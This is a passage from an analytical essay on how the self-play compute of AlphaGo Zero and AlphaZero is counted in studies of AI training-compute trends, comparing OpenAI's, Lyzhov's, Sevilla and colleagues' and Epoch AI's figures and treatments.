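AutoGo's best network wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release with a 40-block network. The repository's description omits how much search each side had, which heavily affects a program's strength, so it is unclear whether this result is remarkable for the money.

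It is also unclear whether this network started from random play, as AlphaGo Zero did. The project's website describes AutoGo as trained from self-play, and the repository includes an experiment that uses only self-play. But on the podcast Jang recommended first training a network on expert games, possibly KataGo's, because this already produces a strong player. A program that starts this way avoids the most wasteful part of self-play, and if the games are KataGo's, it also benefits from the thousands of GPU-days already used to train KataGo.

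## Where do these systems stand in studies of AI compute growth?

Where AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rank depends on whether training compute, the total number of operations used to produce a trained model, includes the self-play games. If it does, AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than any AI system before 2017 and about as much as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020. If only the training steps count, AlphaGo Zero used almost 500 times less than GPT-3, and at least one other system of its time used more. Early studies of compute growth counted self-play, but Epoch AI's database now seems to leave it out.

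### The trend that ended at AlphaGo Zero

In *AI and compute*, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. The 300,000-fold figure includes the compute used for self-play, since OpenAI's value for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, is about 320,000 times its value for AlexNet.

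OpenAI attributed the rise in compute mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Between 2014 and 2016, adding chips to a training run brought diminishing returns. Self-play largely avoids this limit because it is easy to divide among chips. OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the most visible public example of such parallelism. It thought the growth in compute could continue for several years.

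Carey calculated how soon the trend would become unaffordable. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold each year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of these experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the cost of a single experiment would rise from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero to $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, within 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. Specialised chips that made computation 1,000 times cheaper would add another three or four years, so the trend could last 10 years at most.

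The starting cost is uncertain, but costs grow so fast that this makes little difference. If AlphaGo Zero had cost $1 million, costs would have reached each limit only 1.1 to 1.4 years later.

The trend broke long before anyone spent such sums. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found less than one doubling in the computation used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings in the previous three years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives Lyzhov's comparison as a ratio, with GPT-3 using only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend in 2021 would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2–1.5 billion.

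Lyzhov's compute estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was more than three times too high. A reader pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards. The correction makes the slowdown look sharper, since AlphaStar had been one of the few systems that seemed to match AlphaGo Zero.

### One trend or two?

Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 notable machine-learning systems, several times as many as the earlier studies, and reached a different explanation. Their explanation was that a few projects that used very large amounts of compute had formed a separate trend in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo.

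| Group | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

On this view, OpenAI got such a short doubling time by drawing one line through both groups. When Sevilla and colleagues did the same with their own data on 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4.

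The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is thin. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that would select them. They say they are not confident in the distinction. They attribute the split partly to a sudden increase in spending, and cite the inflated $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

Growth in the large-scale group slowed over time. Compute doubled every 3.0 months across the seven large systems from AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version of AlphaGo, to AlphaZero, and every 8.7 months across the 15 from AlphaZero onwards. The 9.9-month figure therefore combines a period of fast growth, in which DeepMind's Go programs were prominent, with much slower growth by other systems.

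Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a trend to only the systems that had set a new record for training compute, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Excluding the two programs raised the number of record-setters after 2016 from seven to nine, because four smaller systems replaced them. It also raised the share of variation that the trend line explained from 66% to 93%. The effect on the growth rate is less clear. With the two programs included, the doubling time is one year in the paper's text but 8.5 months in its table, compared with 7.5 months without them.

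### Epoch AI treats them as outliers

In 2024 Epoch AI updated this work with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when they came out, and excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its main frontier trend.

Epoch AI excluded both programs for two reasons. It considered them "non-central examples of modern machine learning", since they learned to play a game through intensive reinforcement learning and used most of their computation to generate games. They also distorted the trend, making compute growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI excluded them again in a later comparison of models developed in China and elsewhere.

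The effect of the exclusion depends on the kind of curve. Epoch AI found a slowdown around 2018 either way, and fitted two shapes that allow for it:

| Curve | Growth per year after the break, without the two programs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate changes, no jump | 4.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Growth rate changes, with a jump | 4.8-fold | 4.4-fold |

Epoch AI's main text compares growth of 4.2 times a year without the two programs to 3.3 times a year with them. Over six years, the first rate gives more than four times as much growth as the second. But in its statistical appendix, the curve with a jump fits better when the programs are included. With the best-fitting curve for each set of data, the rates are 4.2 and 4.4, so excluding the programs hardly changes the estimate of recent growth. Epoch AI's overall summary was growth of four to five times a year.

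Removing an outlier is reasonable for describing what most developers do, but less so for measuring how much computation anyone has been willing to use, because DeepMind did run those chips.

### The entries that shrank

Epoch AI's compute figures for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero then fell at least 150-fold. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed them as the first models trained with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any earlier model. A later Epoch AI table, whose newest model dates from September 2025, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ and AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10²⁰.

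These numbers match the compute used for the training steps, excluding self-play. Counting operations gives 6.3 × 10²⁰ for the training steps in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, within 4% of Epoch AI's figure. AlphaZero's entry fits a hardware estimate for the preprint's Go run, which gives 1.06 × 10²⁰ operations if 64 second-generation chips, each with a peak of 45 trillion operations per second, ran for 34 hours at 30% utilisation.

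Epoch AI's definition of training compute may explain the change, though it is ambiguous. The *Epoch Database Guide* says to calculate training compute "via GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates". Self-play involves no backpropagation (the backward pass used in training), so counting gradient updates leaves it out. Counting chip-hours could include it, depending on which chips are counted. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, still used this wording in data retrieved in November 2026. Epoch AI's guide to estimation has no rule for self-play.

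The lower figures lead to some odd rankings. AlphaGo Lee appears at 1.9 × 10²¹, almost three times AlphaGo Zero's figure, although AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0. AlphaGo Lee's entry is exactly five times AlphaGo Fan's, so it may be a rough scaling of that figure. AlphaGo Zero ranks fifth among the models released up to that time and AlphaZero twelfth, so AlphaZero would not qualify as a frontier model under Epoch AI's definition.

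Epoch AI may not have treated all game-playing programs alike. KataGo's entry of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations averages 14 trillion per second over its 19-day run. A single V100 can do about that many in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and KataGo used almost 30 GPUs, so this figure also seems to omit self-play. But Student of Games, a later DeepMind program that also combines self-play with search, is listed at 3.7 × 10²², 57 times AlphaGo Zero's figure. That would be surprisingly large for training steps alone.

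AlphaZero still stands out for the number of chips it used. Another Epoch AI table lists 5,064 chips, the 5,000 for self-play plus the 64 for training. The next model to exceed this was GPT-3, with 10,000. Even PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, used only 6,144. The table leaves AlphaGo Zero's undisclosed count blank.

AlphaZero's chip count therefore includes self-play, but its operation count apparently does not. Dividing the operation count by the chip count would suggest that each chip averaged 0.2 trillion operations per second over the 34-hour run, about 0.2% of a first-generation TPU's peak.

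### What the lower figures do to the trend

Excluding self-play reduces AlphaGo Zero's increase in training compute over AlexNet from OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold. GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, becomes the largest system in Epoch AI's table at that point, at 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. Growth before 2017 was still rapid, with training compute doubling every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT.

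With the lower figures, no model in the table passes GNMT until May 2018, so growth appears to stop for 20 months, just when AlphaGo Zero had seemed to extend it. The later standstill that Lyzhov described becomes a milder slowdown, with compute doubling about every eight months between GNMT and GPT-3.

GNMT is also a somewhat uncertain reference point. OpenAI reached a similar figure by multiplying the computation in a published experiment by about 32 to account for the production system's much larger dataset. Still, a slowdown appears after 2016 or 2018 under either convention, and how self-play is counted mainly affects its date and severity.

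### Should generating data count as training?

The argument for leaving self-play out is that studies of training compute do not count the work of producing other systems' data. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled, and GPT-3 from text that people had written. AlphaGo Zero had to make its own data with chips, so a total that includes self-play covers both producing data and learning from it, while the totals for the other systems cover only learning. With an archive of the same 29 million games, DeepMind could have trained the same network using only the 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations of the training steps.

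But no such archive existed, and AlphaGo Zero could learn to play well only through self-play. A developer with only the 64 training workers would have had almost nothing to train on.

If a second team trains a network on KataGo's published games, it can be hard to decide whether the network's compute total should include all, some or none of the computation that produced those games. This problem does not arise for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, because DeepMind generated each system's games during its training run and only for that run.

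A study of how much computation developers use should therefore include self-play, but one that measures only the computation used to adjust networks can leave it out if it does so for every system. Epoch AI's apparent change of convention is defensible for that narrower purpose, but it makes the database misleading for anyone who wants to know how much computation it took to produce AlphaGo Zero.

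The same question now arises for language models, on a smaller scale. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The Epoch AI guide's rule of thumb is that training on a piece of text takes three times as many operations as running the model on it once. Writing the answers therefore takes about a quarter of the operations if developers train once on every answer, and 77% if they train on only one in ten. Self-play took 99.7% of the operations in AlphaZero's chess run.

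| Case | Generation's share of operations | Total with generation, relative to training steps alone |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, trains on every answer | 25% | 1.3 times |
| Language model, trains on one answer in ten | 77% | 4.3 times |
| AlphaZero, chess | 99.7% | about 380 times |

The language-model figures cover only the reinforcement-learning stage. Including the earlier training on existing text would make the effect on the total smaller. However, generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently.

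The EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above a compute threshold, lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI also include it. A Go program is not a general-purpose model, but the same method of counting would include the compute used for AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

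### Compared with current models

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of September 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. The true record is probably higher, because developers have since released stronger models without publishing enough detail to estimate their training compute.

| Comparison | Self-play counted | Training steps only |
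|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's operations | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 relative to AlphaGo Zero | about equal | 480 times |
| Grok 4 relative to AlphaGo Zero | 1,600 times | 770,000 times |
| Average yearly growth, AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 | 2.6-fold | 5.8-fold |

Training compute grew far more slowly than OpenAI's trend under either convention. If it had kept rising tenfold each year from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used more than 10,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's.
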